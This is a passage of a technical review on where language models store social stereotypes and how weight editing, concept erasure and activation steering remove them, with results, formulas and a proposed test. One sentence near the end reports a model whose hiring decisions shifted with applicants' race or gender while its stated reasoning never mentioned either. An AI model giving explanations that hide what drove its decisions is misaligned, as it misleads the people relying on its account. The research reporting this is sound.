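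This experiment is the best editing evidence for the same-store view. A method designed to edit facts, applied to the layers where engineers edit them, removed most of a stereotype from the chosen words and did little other damage. The weaker effect on the ten other occupations suggests that their keys only partly overlap with those of the edited occupations. MEMIT's 11% reduction on LLaMA can't be compared directly with this result, because the two experiments used different layers, targets and measures of bias.

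### Editing whole sentences

Many stereotypes concern a trait rather than a pronoun, so an editing method has to change the probability of a longer piece of text. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, tested seven editing methods on sentence pairs from StereoSet. For each pair, they gave the model the sentence up to and including the word for the group, and used the rest of the less stereotyped version as the target. These targets averaged about ten tokens, compared with one or two for a typical fact.

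They first edited one sentence at a time in Llama 2 7B, using only pairs in which the model had preferred the stereotype. ROME reversed the preference in 95.8% of cases and MEMIT in 94.2%. Both left at least 97% of the model's predictions on unrelated factual prompts unchanged. The edited sentence also usually became more likely than all three paraphrases of the stereotyped sentence (94.6% of cases for ROME and 88.2% for MEMIT).

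The results were very different when Yan and colleagues also paraphrased the less stereotyped sentence. The edited model gave all three of its paraphrases a higher probability than all three paraphrases of the stereotyped sentence in only 5.0% of cases with ROME and 3.1% with MEMIT. Yan and colleagues conclude that the edits generalise poorly. An edit could easily produce this result by raising the probability of one exact sequence of words without changing the model's associations with the group.

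But even a neutral model would usually fail this test. If it ranked the six paraphrases at random, the three less stereotyped ones would all rank above the other three in only 1 of 20 cases, or 5%. A low score could therefore mean either that the model still favors the stereotype or that it has become neutral. The share of individual paraphrase pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype would be more informative.

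Removing many stereotypes requires many edits, and most methods became less reliable as edits accumulated. When Yan and colleagues applied up to 929 edits one after another, the success rate on sentences already edited gradually fell to around 40% for every method except SERAC, which stores edits in an external memory. The share of stereotyped preferences on CrowS-Pairs, a separate bias benchmark, fell from 66.9% to 47.5% after editing with ROME and to 42.1% with MEMIT. The ROME result is close to the ideal of 50%, but accuracy on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two options per question, also fell from 69.1% to about 50%, which is what guessing would give. At least part of the apparent debiasing could therefore come from damage to the model.

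The same problem affects the finding that edits carry over between kinds of bias. After ROME edits on 44 sentences about religion, the model's preference reversed in about 35% of the pairs about race. Every test pair started with a preference for the stereotype, so random damage to the model would also reverse some of them. The reversals therefore could, but need not, mean that stereotypes about religion and race share parts of the network.

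*BiasEdit* trains small additional networks to turn the gradient of a debiasing loss into changes to a language model's weights. The loss is zero when the stereotyped and opposite sentences have the same probability. A second loss term penalises changes to the probability of meaningless sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". In Llama 3 8B, the edits lowered the StereoSet score for gender from 72.3% to 49.2%. The score for preferring meaningful sentences to meaningless ones fell from 95.8% to 82.4%.

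As in the main test by Cai and colleagues, the experiment measured bias on the material it had edited. The networks had trained on other sentences, but they computed each edit from a batch of test sentences, and bias was scored on that same batch. The paper also reports a test that replaced the trait words with synonyms. Most scores in that test were already fairly close to 50% before editing, so there was little bias to remove, and the edit raised Mistral 7B's gender score from 48.2% to 58.2%.

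As with ablation, an edit that damages the model can appear to reduce its bias. Editing GPT-2 medium without the second loss term brought its gender score to 52.6%, but also reduced its preference for meaningful sentences by 52 points.

### Common-sense associations

Weak generalisation may not be a sign that stereotypes differ from facts. Common-sense knowledge is a useful comparison because it often has several right answers (an apple can be green, red or yellow) but need not involve social groups. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MEMIT could correct such knowledge in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. The models judged whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" were plausible, which turned an open-ended association into a true-or-false question.

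Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL, without further training, was right only 51.3% of the time on one dataset, and causal tracing showed no clear pattern. After they fine-tuned it on the task, its accuracy rose to 77.1% and tracing showed clear sites in early MLP layers. The effect peaked at layer 5 of 48 when they corrupted the subject or the verb, and at layer 12 when they corrupted the object. Both sites are earlier than the site for facts in the same model, which is at layer 15. But they come from a fine-tuned model, so they may partly reflect how it learned the task.

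Gupta and colleagues got better results from MEMIT when they adapted it by trying edits at different words and ranges of layers. On one dataset, editing at the verb corrected 88.3% of the wrong judgments, compared with 77.2% for editing at the subject. On the other, editing at the object worked best. A fact editor that fails on a stereotype may therefore be editing at the wrong word. In a sentence about girls being soft, the association could depend on "girls", on "soft" or on both.

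The corrections generalised poorly here as well. In a separate test on the first dataset, editing at the verb corrected 87.9% of the targeted statements, but the model judged only 37.4% of their paraphrases correctly, up from 33.6% before the edit. It also changed its judgment on about 42% of related statements, where its judgment should have stayed the same. On the second dataset, editing at the object raised accuracy on paraphrases from 33.7% to 47.9% and disturbed judgments of related statements less. Since edits to other kinds of statements also generalise poorly, poor generalisation doesn't show that a model stores stereotypes differently.

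Paraphrase tests are often easier for facts. The standard paraphrases in CounterFact keep the subject's exact wording, so the key at the last subject token changes little. Paraphrasing a statement about soil can replace "soil" with "ground" or "land", which produces a different key.

### A small set of weights in BERT

ROME and MEMIT edit only weights in MLP layers. In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Choenni and colleagues (2024) instead searched throughout BERT for the weights to edit. They fine-tuned one version of the model on Wikipedia sentences that followed gender stereotypes and another on the same sentences with the gendered words swapped. They then repeatedly removed the smallest weights from each version while preserving its performance, and compared which weights remained.

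The two versions differed in fewer than 0.5% of these choices, which is still up to about 550,000 weights. Most of the differences were in the last layers, especially in the matrices that produce the output of attention. To edit these weights, Lutz and colleagues moved their values in one version towards or beyond those in the other:

θ′ = θ + α (θ_ref − θ)

Here θ is a selected weight, θ_ref is its value in the other version, and α sets the size of the change. At α = 2, the edit removed the bias measured by a word-association test and hardly changed perplexity. Editing the same number of randomly chosen weights had little or no effect on bias, so the choice of weights mattered.

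This result is precise, but it concerns a bias that Lutz and colleagues had just added. Comparing the two versions reveals where fine-tuning changed the model, which may not be where BERT had stored stereotypes during its original training. The benchmark scores suggest that most of the bias from the original training survived in both versions. The two versions had opposite biases, 0.93 and −0.75, on the word-association test, which covers many of the associations that Lutz and colleagues manipulated. But both still preferred the stereotype on StereoSet, which covers a wider range, with scores of 61.0% and 58.9%.

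Lutz and colleagues also edited a third version, fine-tuned on separate, neutral text. Moving its weights away from those of the stereotyped version removed the bias on the word-association test, but moving them towards those of the anti-stereotyped version gave mixed results. The selected weights therefore have some influence beyond the two models used to find them, though the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of bias.

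### Whether edits reveal where an association was stored

An edit can work perfectly without changing the weights that stored the original association. Suppose layer 5 raises the score of "she" relative to "he" by 2.20 whenever the subject is a nurse. An edit to layer 20 could lower it by 2.20 for the same subject. The model would then give the two pronouns equal probabilities, although layer 5 would still contain the stereotype.

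Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer in GPT-J barely helped predict whether editing that layer would change the fact. They edited each fact at nine layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. The editing method ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Also accounting for how strongly tracing had pointed to that layer raised this only to 94.8%.

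Inserting a false answer may not require finding the true one, so Hase and colleagues also tried four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer did. One could also object that ROME succeeds almost everywhere, which leaves little variation to explain, but results were similar for the other tasks, where the choice of layer explained less and left more for tracing to explain.

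Hase and colleagues argue that tracing does show where a model carries information while processing a prompt, but that editing requires knowing where a change would be most effective. Averaged tracing results also helped identify the last subject token as a better place for ROME edits than other tokens. The researchers warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently, so their result for facts may not apply to stereotypes.

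If editing reveals where a stereotype is stored, it should work best where tracing found the largest effects. The best evidence on this comes from Cai and colleagues, who applied the same edit at three depths. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the probabilities of "he" and "she" for the edited occupations.

| Model | Before editing | Bottom layers | Middle layers | Top layers |
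|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23.4 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama 7B | 24.0 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama 13B | 25.5 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 13.5 |

Editing the bottom layers worked best in all three models, which Cai and colleagues see as confirmation of their tracing results. In Llama 13B, however, editing the middle layers worked almost as well. The ranking of the layers could also come from timing, because the edit acts at the occupation word, and by the top layers attention may already have copied the gender information to the end of the prompt. This may not explain everything, though, since ROME could still rewrite facts at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28.

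*BiasEdit* found the reverse order. Its tracing of GPT-2 medium implicated the lowest MLP layers, yet its best edits to that model changed the last three blocks. The best edits to the other three models were also made within the last three blocks. Edits to the first blocks did more damage to language modelling, perhaps because every later layer depends on their output. Together, the two studies suggest that the best layer to edit depends at least partly on the editing method.

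An edit can even create the site that researchers later find by tracing. When Gupta and colleagues traced their corrected models, they measured an effect of 0.468 at the verb's last token in the model edited there, compared with 0.200 in a model corrected by fine-tuning.

A failed edit is equally hard to interpret. It may mean that the association is stored elsewhere, or that the weights holding it resist change. In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) split GPT-2's weights into the half that mattered most for a task and the other half. They then fine-tuned each half to accept false statements, such as that a British Shorthair is a kind of dog. The half that had predicted the true answers better was harder to change, while random halves showed no such difference. Each half ran with the rest of the model set to zero, so the results may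 not apply to editing a complete model.

An edit's effect on other words is better evidence of how a stereotype is stored than whether the edit succeeds. If removing one association also weakens another, the two probably share a direction or have overlapping keys. DAMA's results on larger LLaMA models are consistent with a shared gender direction. The stereotype and factual-gender coefficients fell by 45% and 37% in the 13B model, 60% and 50% in the 30B model, and 26% and 21% in the 65B model. In the 65B model, the general preference for "he" rose slightly. It should have fallen if the edit had lowered both coefficients just by making pronouns less common.

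## What each answer implies for removing a stereotype

An engineer who wants a model to stop assuming that nurses are women can edit the association word by word, erase a gender direction from the model's internal states, or train the model further on different text. The best option depends on how the model stores the association. With any of them, the engineer also has to choose what probability should replace the old one.

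### A list of edits

If the same-store view is right, an engineer can correct stereotypes one at a time with a method like MEMIT, just as they would correct facts. If the other-sites view is right, they can use the same procedure in different layers. Each edit takes little compute and should do little damage to unrelated knowledge. However, Cai and colleagues' edit removed about two thirds of the pronoun gap for the occupations they edited but only a third for ten they did not edit, so an engineer would have to edit nearly every occupation.

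Stereotypes also involve much more than occupations and pronouns. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) searched about 650,000 short stories by 23 models for associations between personal attributes, such as religion and income, and found 1,580 across ten languages. British raters judged about 15% of the extracted associations harmful, and roughly half of the harmful ones appeared in only one or two languages. An engineer who listed stereotypes only in English would miss many of these. Editing a long list of stereotypes also causes damage, since most of the methods that Yan and colleagues tested became less reliable as edits accumulated.

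### Erasing a direction with LEACE

If many occupations share one gender direction, an engineer can remove that direction without listing the occupations. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) is a widely used method for doing this. It starts with labelled examples, such as a model's internal states for texts about women and texts about men. After erasure, no linear classifier can predict the label from these states better than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

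Belrose and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds exactly when both groups have the same average state. LEACE therefore makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible. For a concept with two groups, their formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [δᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀC⁻¹δ] δ

Here x is a state, μ is the average of all states, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and C is the covariance matrix of the states. The method first whitens the states, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the component along the rescaled δ and undoes the rescaling.

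Erasing gender from one layer of a network may not be enough, because later layers can recompute it from other information. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose "concept scrubbing", which erases the concept at every layer. They fit an eraser to the first layer, pass the edited states to the second, fit another eraser there, and continue to the last layer. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited model could fail because each erasure changes the input to later layers.

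Scrubbing part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. Scrubbing can therefore remove information that a model relies on heavily, but this result doesn't show how much damage scrubbing gender would do.

Belrose and colleagues' gender experiment used only the final layer of BERT. A classifier used that layer's states to predict people's professions from short biographies. For each profession, they measured the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women and men. Erasing gender from the states reduced the average gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the states with gender erased, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement.

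### Why erasure leaves something behind

A proof by He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, helps explain this result. Suppose that 20% of the women and 2% of the men in a set of biographies are nurses. Suppose also that an ideal erasure has made gender unreadable within each occupation, so that male and female nurses have the same average state n, and men and women in other jobs have the same average state o. The averages for all women and all men are then

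women: 0.20 n + 0.80 o
men: 0.02 n + 0.98 o

The difference is 0.18 (n − o). LEACE requires this difference to be zero, which is possible only if n = o. A linear classifier then can't distinguish nurses from anyone else. If an occupation and gender are correlated, LEACE must either remove the linear information about the occupation or leave gender readable among people with the same occupation. BERT's states still predicted professions well after the erasure, so they probably still carried some information about gender within professions.

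He and colleagues tested their theory on photographs of faces and chest X-rays, but the proof does not depend on the kind of data. They also propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each task group instead. For biographies, it would hide gender among nurses and among everyone else while leaving the two occupational groups distinguishable. The engineer would need labels for both gender and occupation. Anyone who knew that a person was a nurse could still guess the person's gender from the share of nurses who are women.

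Both versions protect only against linear classifiers, and a transformer's later MLP layers are not linear. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the states, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data was generated.

### Keeping factual gender

Removing a model's stereotypes should not stop it from using "he" for a king. DAMA, the weight edit from the earlier work on LLaMA, removed most of this factual gender information along with the stereotypes. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried to separate the two with a successor, 2DAMA.

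They put 219 professions without factual gender and 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" into 11 sentence templates. They collected keys and gendered values from the upper MLP layers, as DAMA does, and used these to calculate how each layer's output varies with stereotypical gender and with factual gender.

Plain LEACE would erase every dimension linked to the stereotypes, but 2DAMA keeps those that mainly carry factual gender. At the main setting, these are the dimensions whose stereotype signal is less than 5% as strong as their factual signal. Like DAMA, 2DAMA then builds the erasure into the MLP weights.

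Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that erasing a stereotype leaves factual gender intact under two conditions. The two signals must be independent once the layer's state is known, and they must occupy perpendicular directions. The LEACE formula shows why the angle matters. If δ_b is the stereotype direction and δ_f is the difference between the average states for male and female words like "king" and "queen", the erasure turns δ_f into

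δ_f − [δ_bᵀC⁻¹δ_f / δ_bᵀC⁻¹δ_b] δ_b

This equals δ_f only if the two directions are perpendicular after whitening. They are unlikely to be perpendicular in a real model, because "nurse" and "queen" both have to raise the score of "she" relative to "he". Limisiewicz and colleagues also consider the independence condition unrealistic, so the practical method comes without the guarantee.

In the 12 edited layers of Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes. It also removed 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender, despite its exception for factual dimensions. The two signals therefore overlap, because if they were perpendicular, removing the stereotype signal would have left the covariance with factual gender unchanged.

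In each layer examined, factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions with high covariance, while stereotypes were spread thinly over many. 2DAMA erased 304 to 782 dimensions per layer to reduce stereotypes and kept 12 to 22 to preserve factual gender. This suggests that stereotypes are more distributed than factual gender within a layer, and that one direction can't hold all of a stereotype. However, the experiment used 2,409 prompts for stereotypes and 286 for factual gender. A covariance estimated from 286 prompts can't span more than 286 dimensions, so the unequal number of prompts accounts for some of the difference.

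The table shows the same two coefficients as before, a_s for the influence of stereotypes on pronouns and a_f for the influence of a word's meaning. A successful method should lower the ratio of a_s to a_f.

| Model | Version | a_s | a_f | a_s / a_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | original | 0.234 | 0.311 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | DAMA with LEACE | 0.118 | 0.171 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 0.68 |
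| Llama 2 13B | original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 0.67 |

In Llama 2 7B, 2DAMA cut the influence of stereotypes by 45% and that of factual gender by 40%, so it mostly weakened the influence of gender in general. Making an exception for factual dimensions hardly improved the ratio between the two. The exception helped somewhat more in the 13B model, but in Llama 3 8B the ratio was better without it.

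Losing factual gender matters more in translation, because many languages mark gender on verbs or articles. Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited a translation model. In Czech, editing without the exception for factual gender increased the difference in accuracy between male and female characters from 2.1 to 17.7 points. With more of the factual dimensions protected, the difference was 7.2 points.

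### Removing race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited models' internal states as they ran, without changing their weights. They asked the models to decide whether job applicants should get an interview. The résumés were identical except for details that signalled race or gender, such as the name, and every prompt included an instruction to avoid bias.

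With simple prompts, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points in the four open models tested. The differences grew when the prompts included a company's name, location and a description of its culture, reaching 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. Across all settings and models, including commercial ones, differences by race or gender reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

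To remove this bias, Karvonen and Marks took the difference between the average states for two groups in a separate, synthetic dataset. They rescaled it and set its length to 1 to get a direction u. At every layer and token, they then replaced each state v with

v′ = v − (u · v − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit gives every applicant the same neutral value along u. Setting that value to zero instead left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers in early tests.

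The edit reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a college such as Morehouse, which is historically Black, or Emory. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B.

Karvonen and Marks's result is strong evidence that a shared direction can control decisions in contexts very different from the ones used to find it. They contrast it with earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who halved racial bias in two smaller models but found that the edit transferred poorly between prompts. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and token, so their result shows little about where models store the associations. They also did not aim to erase the stereotypes themselves, and they point out that an edited model may still associate nurses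 with caregiving, which the training text may link to gender.

### Retraining on changed data

If a stereotype is spread across the network and some of the weights behind it also serve other purposes, an engineer can't isolate the stereotype and has to change what the model learns. One way to do this is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training sentences with the group words swapped, so that "the nurse said he" becomes as common as "the nurse said she".

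*Fairness Mediator* compared this method with five other existing ones on Llama chat models. The method was the most effective of the six, but it took 908 minutes and lowered general performance by an average of 1.83%. Those figures are for further training of a finished model, and pre-training it again would take far longer. Swapping gendered words carelessly would also teach the model that Marie Curie was a man.

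The paper's own method adjusts the outputs of selected MLP layers while the model runs, until all groups are equally likely. It needed 2.3 minutes of training. On average, it reduced two bias scores by 84% and 80%, which suggests that retraining the model isn't always necessary. However, both scores come from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions.

Retraining doesn't guarantee removal either. In the fine-tuning experiments by Chandna and colleagues, the important connections changed while the bias stayed the same.

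### Even odds, the true base rate or no use of the group

*Fairness Mediator* and Cai and colleagues' edit both aim for even odds. That is sensible when a model chooses a pronoun for an unnamed nurse, but not for every question. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to describe patients with 18 medical conditions, running ten prompts 100 times for each condition. Of the 935 patients with rheumatoid arthritis whose gender GPT-4 stated, 911 (97%) were female. This exaggerates the true share, which is about 66% according to a study that Ahsan and colleagues cite, but even odds would understate it.

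GPT-4 ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely. If a single word determined the patient's gender, this setting would raise an accurate 66% to only 72%, still far below 97%. Zack and colleagues also found that changing the temperature made little difference.

GPT-4 can also introduce a gender imbalance. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, 90% of the heart failure patients it generated were male, although men make up only about half of real cases.

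To make a model match the true base rate, an engineer would have to weaken its gender leanings by different amounts. The table converts the percentages into logit gaps between "female" and "male", treating GPT-4's output frequencies as its probabilities.

| Condition | Women in GPT-4's cases | Women in reality | GPT-4's gap | Correct gap | Share of gap to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 97% | 66% | 3.48 | 0.66 | 19% |
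| Multiple sclerosis | 96% | 76% | 3.18 | 1.15 | 36% |
| Sarcoidosis | 84% | 64% | 1.66 | 0.58 | 35% |
| Heart failure | 10% | about 50% | −2.20 | 0 | 0% |

Weakening the whole gender direction by one factor would leave the gender odds wrong for some conditions. Erasing the direction would give every condition the same odds, which could still favor one gender if the model has a general preference for it. Matching each condition's true base rate requires something closer to separate edits for each condition, even if the model stores all the leanings along one direction.

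It also requires choosing a population. Limisiewicz and colleagues cite figures from 2021 showing that women made up over 70% of doctors in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania but 36% in the United States.

For decisions about individuals, the best goal is often for the model to ignore the person's group. Zack and colleagues also gave GPT-4 teaching cases chosen because the list of likely diagnoses should be the same for every group. In one case, a teenager had a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked that diagnosis first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men, often putting gonorrhoea first instead. An accurate base rate would not justify this difference. But a model that ignored sex altogether would handle prostate cancer poorly, so this goal can apply only to particular decisions.

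An engineer can't rely on a prompt to set the target. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it over-represented women and Black patients whatever the disease. When they told it to consider how common each disease is in different groups, its output hardly changed.

The problem persists in newer models. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer. Gender shares were off by more than 20 percentage points for 10 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and 12 with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4. Both newer models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever gender was more common among real patients.

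### Good benchmark scores

Recent models get nearly perfect scores on some bias benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 99.7% on BBQ. The right answer to many of BBQ's questions is "unknown", so a model can do well by learning to give that answer. That strategy doesn't work for writing a story, because the characters need jobs, incomes and families.

Le Jeune and colleagues used this difference in *StereoTales*. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as being a woman or having a high income, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Three language models then extracted the attributes that the model writing the story had added. The researchers counted an association if it was statistically significant and the added attribute was at least twice as common as in that model's stories overall. They classed it as harmful if the median rater agreed that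 it reinforced a harmful stereotype.

Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, including models that do extremely well on the BBQ bias benchmark. Larger and more capable models did no better. All 23 linked non-binary characters to the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters to finance. The link from administrative support jobs to women appeared in all ten languages.

This test has a weakness as a measure of removal, because it compares a model's stories with one another and not with real populations. If a model made 90% of administrative workers women and 45% of all characters women, it would fail the test for associating the job with women, even if 90% were the true share and the model therefore met the base-rate target.

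### A test for removal

To check whether an edit removed a stereotype, an engineer should first define the target, then test the edited model on material not used in the edit. For gender and occupations, that means leaving some occupations out of the edit entirely. The test should report both the gap in probability between "he" and "she" and their combined probability, because the gap also shrinks when a model stops predicting pronouns.

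The prompts should include other languages and paraphrases that replace the occupation word. How well an edit transfers between languages varies. When Limisiewicz and colleagues edited their translation model using German prompts, the accuracy gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped characters in Czech fell from 26.3 to 15.1 points. With English prompts, it fell only to 21.2.

Testing whether a stereotype remains requires indirect tasks, because a model can balance its pronouns and still treat people differently. Suitable tasks include stories, translations and hiring decisions, especially if the only clue to a person's group is something like their college. The test should compare the model's decisions, because its explanations may not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent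 race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

After an edit to remove a stereotype, the model should still use the right pronouns for "king" and Marie Curie and keep its general abilities. A control edit of the same size in random directions would show how much of any improvement comes from damage to the model.

Finally, the engineer should fine-tune the edited model on unrelated text and repeat all these tests. In the BERT experiment, retraining a single classifier was enough to bring back much of the bias, and fine-tuning a whole model gives it many more ways to relearn the association. Fine-tuning can also weaken an edit applied while the model runs, by moving the gender direction away from the one the engineer measured.
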